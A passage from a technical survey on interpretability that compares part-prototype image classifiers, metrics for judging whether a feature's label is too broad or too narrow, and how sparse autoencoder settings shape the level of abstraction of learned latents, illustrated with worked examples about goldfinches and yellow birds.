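The table compares LucidPPN with its grey branch and with PIP-Net, an earlier prototype model that learns consistent parts by comparing altered copies of each image. The grey branch's results come from a separate comparison, in which LucidPPN's accuracy differed by up to half a point from the figures shown here.

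| Dataset | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Grey branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 84.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 88.2% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds) | 91.8% | 95.0% | 93.6% |

Colour adds nothing for cars, which makes sense because the same model comes in many colours. More surprisingly, it adds only about one point for birds. One reason may be that a greyscale image keeps differences in brightness. The conversion that Pach and colleagues use turns pure yellow into a light grey, at 89% of the brightness of white, and pure red into a dark grey, at 30%, so the grey branch can still distinguish a yellow breast from a red one.

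When Pach and colleagues randomly rotated the hues of the bird photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. The grey branch necessarily stayed at 80.3%, because the edit preserved the brightness of every pixel. PIP-Net's large drop shows that a prototype pictured as a bird's head can depend heavily on the head's colour, even if this isn't obvious from the picture.

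Sixty crowd workers, 30 for each model, then did a guessing task much like the one in the ProtoConcepts study. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN's explanations and 60.0% with PIP-Net's, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). LucidPPN's explanations also marked each part on a drawing of a bird, so separating out the colour may not account for the whole improvement.

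LucidPPN can show whether a match failed on colour or on something else, and which colours a prototype accepts. It doesn't separate shape from texture. It also doesn't show whether a prototype represents a species or a broader group, because in both branches a canary matches "goldfinch breast" nearly as well as a goldfinch does.

### Prototypes for groups of species

A bird family tree lets researchers control the level of abstraction directly. In *What Do You See in Common?*, Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024) look for visible traits that all descendants of a common ancestor share and related groups lack. Their model, HComP-Net, has a separate set of ten prototypes for each branch leaving every branching point of the tree. It identifies a bird by choosing a branch at each point until it reaches a species.

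Ordinary training can fill the higher branches with *over-specific* prototypes, which match only some of the species under a branch. For example, a model could recognise the cat family using one prototype for a lion's mane and another for a bobcat's spotted back. Together they would cover both species but capture nothing the two share.

HComP-Net discourages this with two loss terms. Let $g_b$ be a prototype's highest score on image $b$, between 0 and 1, and let $B_d$ be the images of species $d$ in the current training batch. For one prototype, the terms are

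$$L_{\text{specific}} = -\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{own branch}} \log \tanh\Big(\sum_{b\in B_d} g_b\Big), \qquad L_{\text{sister}} = \sum_{d\,\in\,\text{sister branches}} \max_{b\in B_d} g_b .$$

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. The first term is therefore small if the prototype responds to every species in its own branch, and large if it stays inactive on even one of them. The second term grows when the prototype responds to species in a sister branch, which is one that splits off at the same branching point.

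Imagine a branch that contains two species, the American goldfinch and the house finch, and a sister branch that contains the yellow warbler. With one image per species, three candidate prototypes for the finch branch might have these values:

| Prototype | Goldfinch | House finch | Yellow warbler | $L_{\text{specific}}$ | $L_{\text{sister}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.90 |
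| Wing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Thick, conical beak | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The yellow breast does badly on both terms because house finches lack it and yellow warblers have it. The wing occurs in both finches but also in the warbler. Manogaran and colleagues weight the two terms by 0.05 and 0.1, which gives total penalties of 0.25 for the breast, 0.12 for the wing and 0.05 for the beak. The beak is the best candidate for a trait of the finch branch, although its individual scores on the finches are lower than the wing's.

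Some branches may have no local trait that all their species share. HComP-Net therefore learns a mask $M$ for each prototype that ends up close to 1 if the prototype seems to be shared and close to 0 if it is over-specific. The mask depends on $P$, the product of the prototype's best scores on each species in its branch. With the weights in the paper, the mask adds $M(0.5 - 2P)$ to the loss, so $M = 1$ lowers the loss only if $P$ is above 0.25. $P$ is 0.64 for the beak and about 0.05 for the yellow breast, so the model would keep the beak and mask the breast. Masked prototypes still contribute to the classification, but researchers don't interpret them as shared traits.

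Multiplying the species scores makes the test stricter for larger groups. A prototype that scores 0.9 on every species passes with 13 species, where $P = 0.254$, but fails with 14, where $P = 0.229$. Some truly general traits could therefore get a mask near 0 high in the tree.

Manogaran and colleagues tested HComP-Net on 190 of CUB's species, whose tree has 184 branching points, after removing the backgrounds from the photographs. It identified 70.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 36.2% for HPnet, a 2019 model that also puts prototypes in a hierarchy, and 84.2% for an ordinary classifier with the same underlying network as HComP-Net. Some of the gap between HComP-Net and the ordinary classifier comes from making many decisions in a row. The tree is up to 25 levels deep, and even 99% accuracy at each level would give only 78% accuracy over 25 levels.

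They also measured *part purity*, or how consistently a prototype peaks on the same body part across images. It is the share of a species' ten best-matching images in which a given part lies near the peak, taken from the species with the lowest share. Averaged over the prototypes, purity was 0.77 for HComP-Net and 0.14 for HPnet. About 17% of HComP-Net's prototypes were masked as over-specific, and their purity averaged only 0.29. One of these, a prototype for gull legs, hardly responded to the red-legged kittiwake, whose legs are shorter than those of the other two species in its group.

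Too much pressure to find shared traits hurts performance. Raising the weight of $L_{\text{specific}}$ from 0.05 to 2 cut the masked share to 0.55%, but accuracy dropped to 53.2% and purity to 0.69. Without that loss term, accuracy was 58.3%, so a little pressure helps.

The best evidence that the prototypes are general comes from a test on four bird species that Manogaran and colleagues left out of training. Depending on the species, the model placed 53% to 97% of the images on the correct branch, one level above the species, compared with 10% to 49% for HPnet.

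HComP-Net's prototypes have a definite place in the hierarchy, but it is unclear which property they respond to. One prototype appears on the heads of two pelican species, and Manogaran and colleagues suggest that it captures the birds' white crowns. Part purity can't test this interpretation, because a prototype for the shape of the crown would peak in the same place. A prototype that occurs throughout a group also doesn't necessarily represent the group. The beak prototype in the example above responds to both finches and not to the warbler, but "conical beak" describes it better than "finch".

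### Criticisms and newer models

In *This looks like what?* (2025), Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues review 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 on part-prototype models. They object that matching a patch to a prototype doesn't specify whether shape, colour or texture made the two similar. In their view, ProtoConcepts leaves the user to infer the shared property, and LucidPPN clarifies only the colour. They also doubt that captions from a vision-language model would help, since a caption describes what the vision-language model detects in the patch. Nauta and colleagues at least test the prototype model itself, by changing the input and checking whether the prototype still responds.

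Another criticism is that a common definition of a prototype sets no level of detail. It defines a prototype as a "visual concept", meaning any part of an image that people could name. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird. Someone has to decide which of these a prototype should represent, because a better training method can't settle that by itself.

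The review also states that these models cannot represent prototypes as hierarchical structures. HComP-Net is a counterexample, at least where biologists have already supplied the hierarchy. But it doesn't address the point about barbs and feathers, because its tree orders kinds of bird rather than parts of a bird.

Models from 2026 mostly address other weaknesses. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) criticise LucidPPN for needing a separate model to find the parts. Their model trains in a single stage and gives each class a fixed set of prototype directions at right angles to one another. At every location, the scores for all classes' prototypes add up to 1, so a patch can't strongly match several prototypes at once. This reduces overlap between prototypes but makes a general reading harder to represent. Goldfinches and canaries share no prototypes, so "yellow breast" would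 need a separate prototype for each species, and the two would split the score for the same patch.

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, take the opposite approach and let all classes share one collection of prototypes. They learn the prototypes without class labels, from the patch vectors of an existing network that they leave unchanged. A single prototype for yellow breasts could then support both goldfinches and canaries. Their main aim is stability. On a benchmark that alters the image and measures how much the prototypes' responses change, the transformer version of ProtoQuant scored 0.07, the convolutional version 6.8 and ProtoPNet 23.7, where lower is better. The transformer version's accuracy fell by 0.35 points after the changes, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. Stable responses make a prototype's picture a more reliable guide to when the prototype will match, but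 they don't show which property of the picture matters.

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) lets one prototype consist of several vectors from separate regions instead of a single patch, since features such as horns and facial markings don't fit neatly into a rectangle. This should make whole parts easier to represent, but a prototype that covers more of the animal also gives the viewer more properties to choose from when interpreting a match.

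The user study in *DisParQ* (2026) comes closer to testing what people think a prototype means. Participants see pictures of one prototype and a new image with four lettered regions, and choose the region where the model finds that prototype. If one region showed a yellow wing and another a grey breast, people who read the prototype as "yellow" and people who read it as "breast" would choose different regions, and only one group could be right.

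## Scoring labels that are too broad or too narrow

A correctly labelled feature should be active on the inputs its label applies to and inactive on the rest. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) checked this for thousands of features in convolutional networks, using images whose contents were already labelled. It combined five image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

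For each feature, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $L$ the set of pixels with a given label, the score is the *intersection over union* (IoU),

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|} .$$

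A feature counted as a detector for a label if its IoU with that label was above 0.04. When several labels passed this threshold, only the one with the highest IoU was assigned to the feature.

Even a feature's best-scoring label can have a low IoU. On the project website, Bau and colleagues show examples with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train", whose scores range from about 0.09 to 0.29. The scores may be low because a feature can respond to an object but be active on only part of it. If a feature responded to every bird, but only at the breast, it would mark about ten of the goldfinch's 49 patches. Its IoU would be about 0.2 with "bird" and close to 1 with "breast", so "breast" would score higher even if the feature relied on the whole bird.

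The fixed threshold also makes common labels harder to match to features. Every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. A feature that marks 0.5% of the pixels can have an IoU of at most about $0.5/9 \approx 0.055$ with such a colour, even if every marked pixel has that colour. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, the maximum IoU is below the threshold of 0.04, so no feature could count as its detector.

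Keeping only one label per feature discards the evidence for other labels. Suppose one feature has an IoU of 0.21 with "bird" and 0.20 with "yellow", and another has 0.21 with "bird" and 0.02 with "yellow". Both would be labelled "bird", although the first looks much more like a detector of yellow birds. In one of Bau and colleagues' examples, a person described a feature as "horizontal lines", while the method chose "crosswalk", an object that has horizontal lines. They also limited how broad a label could be by manually excluding 29 words they considered overly general, such as "machine" for a car.

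Raters checked the labels by looking at the 15 image regions that activated a feature most and judging whether a phrase described most of them. Among features that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the method's labels in the lowest layer and 71% in the highest, compared with 82% and 91% of labels written by people. Since the raters saw only top-activating regions, these figures provide little evidence about whether a label is at the right level of abstraction.

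### Recall, precision and overlap

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 earlier evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval. Each method compares two lists that have one entry per input: how active the feature is, and whether the label applies. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the feature is active and $L$ the extension of the label. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|} .$$

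If the label is treated as a prediction of the feature's activity, recall is the share of inputs that activate the feature that also fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Some papers instead treat the feature as a detector of the label, which swaps the two names.

Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 40 yellow birds in the probing set of 1,000 images. The five labels then have these scores:

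| Label | Images it covers | Active images it covers | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goldfinch | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| yellow bird | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 100 | 40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| breast | 150 | 40 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| bird | 200 | 40 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Recall is perfect for "yellow bird" and every broader label, while precision is perfect for "yellow bird" and "goldfinch". Only IoU gives "yellow bird" a higher score than all the other labels. Its ranking of the wrong labels is less informative, since "breast" scores 0.27 and "goldfinch" 0.25 only because of how many birds of each sort the set contains.

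If a researcher looks only at the top ten images and all of them are goldfinches, every label in the table has a recall of 1. Bau and colleagues measured essentially this when they asked people about the top regions. Switching to IoU doesn't help if only those ten images count as active. "Goldfinch" would then score 1 and "yellow bird" would score $10/40 = 0.25$. The threshold for counting an image as active can therefore decide which label scores highest.

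Correlation avoids the problem because it uses the activations themselves. The earlier feature has a value of 10 on the goldfinches, 6 on the other yellow birds and 0 elsewhere. Its correlation is 0.97 with "yellow bird", the correct label, and 0.69 with "goldfinch", so the correct label scores higher.

### Removing and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues use two tests to find out which metrics can detect a label at the wrong level. Both tests change which inputs have a feature's correct label. The *missing labels test* imitates a label that is too narrow by removing the correct label from each input it applies to with a probability of one half. The *extra labels test* imitates a label that is too broad by adding the correct label to randomly chosen other inputs until it covers about twice as many. "Yellow bird" would lose about 20 of its 40 images in the first test and gain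 about 40 random ones in the second.

A good metric should give the damaged label a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues scale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and count the features for which the score drops by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score drops by that much for more than 90% of features in both tests.

They tested 18 metrics in eight settings. Four used neurons from the final or a hidden layer of image classifiers trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes. Two used CUB's bird attributes, one with the concept neurons of a concept bottleneck model and the other with probes on CLIP. The last two used the output neurons of GPT-2 language models. They also simulated features that match their labels perfectly and are active on between half of the inputs and one in 10,000.

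The table shows 11 of the metrics, with the share of features for which the score dropped, averaged over the experimental settings.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
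| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Only five of the 18 metrics clearly pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

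A metric that passes on average can still fail in particular cases. For the output neurons of the Places365 classifier, IoU dropped for only 57% of features when half of the labels were missing, while correlation dropped for 99%. Cosine similarity lost almost all of its ability to pick out the correct labels when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, even though this does not change what the neurons distinguish.

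The researchers tested the metrics on neurons whose correct label is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. On ImageNet, recall scored 0.999 with the 1,000 class names and their neurons. When the researchers added 400 superclasses and neurons for them, recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell only from nearly 1 to 0.94. A metric can therefore look almost perfect when all the candidate labels are at one level and fail when broader ones are added.

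Random labels only roughly approximate a mistake like calling a goldfinch detector "bird", so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet. They replaced each ImageNet class with its smallest superclass, and each superclass with its largest subclass. With real superclasses, IoU dropped for 99.8% of neurons and recall for none, almost exactly as with random labels. Other metrics changed more. AUC still failed the test, but it dropped for 52% of neurons, compared with 17% for random labels, perhaps because many real superclasses are more than twice as large as the class. Neither version of the tests includes labels that overlap without one containing the other, so the tests don't show how well a metric separates "yellow" from "bird" when the feature represents yellow birds.

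### Why the level of the winning label depends on the test images

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active image fits the label better than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. For the yellow-bird feature, all 40 active images fit "bird", as do 160 of the 960 inactive ones. The label "bird" therefore has an AUC of $(800 + 80)/960 \approx 0.92$, although the feature is inactive for four out of five birds. The label "goldfinch" has an AUC of only 0.63.

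Easy negatives make this worse. If we add 99,000 images that show neither birds nor anything yellow, the AUC of "bird" rises to 0.9992. The correct label scores 1, so the difference is too small to count as a drop in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. The IoU of "bird" stays at 0.20, because IoU ignores images that neither activate the feature nor fit the label. The problem matters especially for SAE latents, because training encourages them to be active on few inputs.

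Top-and-random sampling has a similar effect. To save effort, an evaluator tests the label on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs. For the yellow-bird feature, 25 active images and 25 random ones would include about four birds that aren't yellow. The label "bird" would correlate with the feature at about 0.85 in this sample, compared with 0.41 in the full set.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* uses this kind of sample, with five top-activating and five random images per latent. Its scores are low, but they could still be too high for broad labels. It scores each square of an image separately, so if a latent were active only on a bird's breast, the label "bird" would score lower for wrongly predicting activity on the wings. But if the latent represented yellow birds, five random images from a varied collection would contain few birds of other colours to show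 that "bird" is too broad.

Evaluations with generated images tend to favour narrow labels instead. The evaluator uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures that fit the label and checks whether they activate the feature more than ordinary photographs do. Pictures of goldfinches would all activate the yellow-bird feature, so "goldfinch" would score as well as "yellow bird". The ordinary photographs count as negatives even if some of them show goldfinches, so labels are missing from the start. Evaluators therefore use metrics that missing labels hardly affect, such as inverse AUC, which measures how well the activation predicts the label, and the difference in mean activation between images that fit the label and images that don't. But such metrics also can't detect that a label is too narrow. On the probing set, the inverse AUC for the yellow-bird feature is 0.98 for "goldfinch" and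 0.60 for "bird".

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, and combining the two into an F1 score. They also suggest having a separate model decide which real images fit the label, so that a photograph of a goldfinch no longer counts as a negative.

### Labels from a language model and an image generator

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to find labels as well as to test them. The method starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. In each round, a language model proposes a new label based on the scores so far, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The label's score is the feature's mean activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general label based on the top three, and the method selects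 the label with the highest score.

The language model can move to a broader label when the evidence supports it, for example from "strawberry" and "cherry" to "red fruit". It also isn't restricted to a fixed list of concepts. On average, a quarter of the concepts that LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

Scoring by mean activation could still favour narrow labels. The feature with a value of 10 on goldfinches and 6 on other yellow birds would average 10 on pictures of goldfinches. It would average 7 on the generator's pictures of yellow birds if they had the same mix of species as the probing set. "Goldfinch" would then score higher, even if the language model had proposed "yellow bird".

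The benchmark results don't rule this out, since their AUC is the inverse kind and also uses generated images. For an ImageNet classifier, LINE had an AUC of 0.97, and three earlier methods had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.88. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between a feature's activations and how well real images match its label, as judged by a model similar to CLIP. LINE again came first for that classifier, but its correlation was only about 0.08. For both Places365 classifiers, an earlier method that summarises descriptions of the most active image regions had a higher correlation than LINE but a lower AUC.

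### Choosing the examples for an automatic labeller

Meissen and colleagues compared ways of presenting images to a multimodal model that writes labels. To score a label, they gave it to a model along with new images and asked which images the label applied to. They then used precision, recall and F1 to compare the answers with the feature's activity. They used synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images.

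Using 24 examples instead of one raised F1 from 48% to 61% for faces, from 64% to 68% for tissue and from 63% to 70% for satellite images. For faces, F1 was highest when the examples came from roughly the top fifth of active images. For tissue and satellite images, it was highest when they came from the top half or slightly more, and clearly lower when they came from the most extreme images. This supports the earlier advice to show labellers some weaker responses, at least for real photographs.

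Their results for negatives are harder to reconcile with the case for near misses. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, F1 was as follows:

| Negative examples | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real images | 58.6–59.7% | 63.4–64.1% | 61.7–61.8% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

The generated pairs were meant to differ only in the concept. They worked best for faces, where a model can add or remove glasses, and poorly for concepts such as "open water" that fill the image. Using similar real images as negatives worked worse than using no negatives, whereas Bouanani and colleagues found that near misses improved labels. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the desired concept are rare. If so, a labeller could easily mistake some other difference for the feature's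 meaning.

The way they scored labels may also have hidden some of the benefit. They tested each label on up to 100 active and 100 inactive images. If the inactive images were chosen at random, few of them will fit a label that is slightly too broad, so its score will drop only a little. For the yellow-bird feature, a balanced test with 40 active and 40 random inactive images would include about seven birds among the inactive images. The F1 of "bird" would be about 0.92, and that of "goldfinch" would be 0.40. On all 1,000 images, "goldfinch" still has an F1 of 0.40 but "bird" has only 0.33, so balancing the test would reverse the order of the two wrong labels.

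### Matching latents to bird attributes

Another approach is to start from a list of annotated concepts and look for latents that match them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They use CUB's 312 bird attributes and the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each concept, they find the latent with the highest F1. They count a latent as active whenever its value is above zero, so weak responses matter as much as strong ones.

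They also allow up to three latents to represent a concept together. Their procedure first picks a latent that fits the concept well, weighting precision more than recall. It then sets aside the images that latent covers and looks for another that fits the rest. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active, and the procedure stops when adding a latent no longer raises the group's F1. If one latent covered goldfinches and another covered the other 30 yellow birds, the pair would match "yellow bird" perfectly.

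Groups of latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents. As a check, Klotz and colleagues ran the same procedure on an untrained SAE and on random activations, and the scores were clearly lower. Two common measures of whether latents have a single meaning changed much less on the bird photographs. All the trained SAEs still scored well below simple probes trained on the attributes, so a few matching latents missed much of the attribute information in the model's vectors.

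The procedure joins latents only with "or", so it can build a broad concept from narrow latents but not a narrow concept from broad ones. Klotz and colleagues justify using groups with the example of a "striped belly", which is split between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. A group that is active when either latent is active would match every striped bird and every visible belly. For "yellow bird", a latent for "yellow" has an F1 of 0.57 and a latent for "bird" has an F1 of 0.33. Joining them with "or" covers 260 images and has an F1 of only 0.27, while joining them with "and" would match the concept perfectly.

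Some mismatches are differences in level of abstraction or location. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed birds with orange underparts, so the latents seem to represent orange plumage in general. For the COCO category "sports ball", all four top images were about tennis, and at least one had no visible ball. Other mismatches came from the annotations. For example, annotators had not marked one bird's clearly striped breast as striped. A low score can mean that a latent represents something different from the attribute, or that the attribute's labels are wrong.

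### Labels that no score can separate

Scoring can only identify the best of the available labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a feature will score poorly if its concept is missing from Broden, and Klotz and colleagues state the same limit for their annotations. If "yellow bird" is not on the list, the best label for the yellow-bird feature is "yellow", with an IoU of 0.40. An unreliable yellow detector that was active on a haphazard 40 of the 100 yellow images would score the same, so the IoU alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the feature is noisy. A hierarchy of labels can help in choosing between "goldfinch" and "bird", but it doesn't add missing combinations such as "yellow bird".

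Allowing any description creates the opposite problem. For the feature that was active on 40 yellow birds and five close-up lemons, "yellow bird" has an IoU of $40/45 \approx 0.89$, while "yellow bird or close-up lemon" has an IoU of 1. Scoring labels this way counts the lemons as part of what the feature represents, but the theories of content disagree about whether they are.

A score also cannot separate labels that apply to the same images, as "yellow bird" and "yellow breast" do in the probing set. Every metric in NeuronEval depends only on the feature's activations and on which inputs fit the label, so the two labels get identical scores for any feature. Pixel labels like Broden's would separate them, since a breast covers fewer pixels than a bird. But a feature that responds to yellow birds and is most active on the breast would then be labelled "yellow breast".

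## How the dictionary sets the level of a feature

Scoring methods search for the best label for each of a fixed set of features. But the latents of a sparse autoencoder depend on the number of entries in the dictionary and the pressure to keep most of them inactive, both of which researchers choose before training. For the same model and images, these settings can determine whether "bird", "yellow bird" or "goldfinch" gets its own latent.

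### What the training loss rewards

The SAE loss given earlier is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the summed activation of the latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out that with longer dictionary vectors, the activations and the penalty could shrink without the network becoming any sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Another common design, TopK, replaces the penalty with a limit and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each patch. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over many patches, so some patches can use more latents than others.

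To see how the settings affect the level, suppose that each image in the probing set supplies one patch vector, built from three perpendicular unit vectors: $b$ for bird, $y$ for yellow, and $g$ for whatever distinguishes goldfinches from other yellow birds. The 160 images of non-yellow birds give $b$, the 60 of yellow things that are not birds give $y$, the 30 of yellow birds other than goldfinches give $b+y$, and the 10 of goldfinches give $b+y+g$. We can ignore the remaining 740 images.

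Two latents, along $b$ and $y$, rebuild everything except $g$, which leaves a squared error of 10. A third latent could lie along $b+y+g$ and represent goldfinches, or along $b+y$ and represent yellow birds:

| Third latent | Squared error | Summed activation | Loss with $\lambda=0.2$ | Loss with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goldfinch | 0 | 297 | **59** | 297 |
| yellow bird | 10 | 277 | 65 | **287** |

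The "goldfinch" latent removes the remaining error. The "yellow bird" latent doesn't, but it lets all 40 yellow birds use one latent instead of two. A light penalty therefore favours "goldfinch" and a heavy one favours "yellow bird". With room for a fourth latent, the dictionary could have both. (These totals assume that latents respond at full strength. In practice the penalty shrinks activations slightly, but the order stays the same.)

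### Splitting, and whether there are basic units

As a dictionary grows, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64-encoded text that split, in a larger dictionary, into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If "bird" split into one latent per species, the dictionary would have no "bird" latent, even though every species' vector still contained $b$.

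Splitting isn't always a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Both latents are easy to identify, and for some purposes the pair may be more useful than a single latent.

Large dictionaries can also merge concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active on a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active on a blue square. The "yellow bird" latent in the table likewise needs only one activation where separate "yellow" and "bird" latents would need two.

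Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units don't break down further. They tested SAEs for two language models, mainly GPT-2, for which they trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

One test of completeness was to insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated existing ones and had to replace them. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

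Training a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first tests whether latents break down further. One such SAE rebuilt the vector for a latent about Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, "German" and words starting with a capital E. These parts tended to resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries. A "yellow bird" latent would presumably break down into "yellow" and "bird".

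Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields canonical units, and they recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Their evidence that latents are divisible is less conclusive than their evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and a latent that we can write as a sum of parts might still work as one unit inside the model. But the results do undermine the inference from "this dictionary has a goldfinch latent" to "goldfinch is one of the model's basic features", since a dictionary of another size might have split or merged that latent.

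### Why a "bird" latent can miss goldfinches

In absorption, the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover. An example with two vectors shows why. Let $b$ stand for what all birds share and $g$ for everything that distinguishes goldfinches, including their colour. Both vectors have length 1, and they are orthogonal. A plain bird is $b$ and a goldfinch is $b+g$, as in the parent-plus-offset geometry described earlier. The probing set has 190 plain birds and 10 goldfinches.

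| Dictionary | Activation on a plain bird | Activation on a goldfinch | Total for 200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents along $b$ and $g$ | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 210 |
| Latents along $b$ and $b+g$ | 1 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 | about 204 |

The 1.41 is $\sqrt2$, the length of $b+g$. Since the dictionary vector in that direction has length 1, its latent needs an activation of $\sqrt2$ to rebuild a goldfinch by itself. Both dictionaries rebuild every patch perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the second. Training therefore favours a "bird" latent that does not activate on goldfinches.

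A "bird" latent can be inactive on a vector that contains $b$ because the SAE's encoder has its own weights, separate from the dictionary. If the encoder weights for "bird" are $b-g$, the latent's value is 1 on a plain bird and $1-1=0$ on a goldfinch.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a share $\delta$ of the parent vector moves into the child's latent. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the dictionary vectors, so the activation on a goldfinch would fall from 2 to 1. With the length fixed, it is

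$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$. Every additional bit of absorption lowers the penalty in both versions.

The effect on the label "bird" is easy to miss because the latent responds to 190 of the 200 birds, giving the label an IoU of 0.95, and its top-activating images show many different species. When the latent is inactive on a goldfinch, the patch vector still contains $b$, but the "goldfinch" latent supplies it in the reconstruction. A researcher who relied on the label might wrongly conclude that the model failed to recognise a bird. "Bird, except goldfinches" would describe the latent correctly but would poorly describe what the model represents. The label "bird" becomes less accurate as more species get their own latents. If such latents covered all 40 yellow birds, the "bird" latent would respond only to the other 160,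 and the label's IoU would be 0.8.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by having them name the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. In an SAE for Gemma 2, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its dictionary vector contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this latent off strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's vector, switching it off had no significant effect.

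"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. In the sparsest dictionaries, the latents for a given first letter rarely responded to words starting with other letters, but they missed many words that did start with that letter. In the least sparse dictionaries, they missed fewer of the right words but responded to more of the wrong ones.

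A general latent can respond more weakly when a specific feature is present, even if the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. In a simulation, Chanin and colleagues let a specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent responded at 0.67 instead of 1. A "yellow" latent could likewise respond weakly to goldfinches in summer, even though they are hardly yellow in winter.

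### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to protect general latents by training several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like a Russian doll. If $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the loss is

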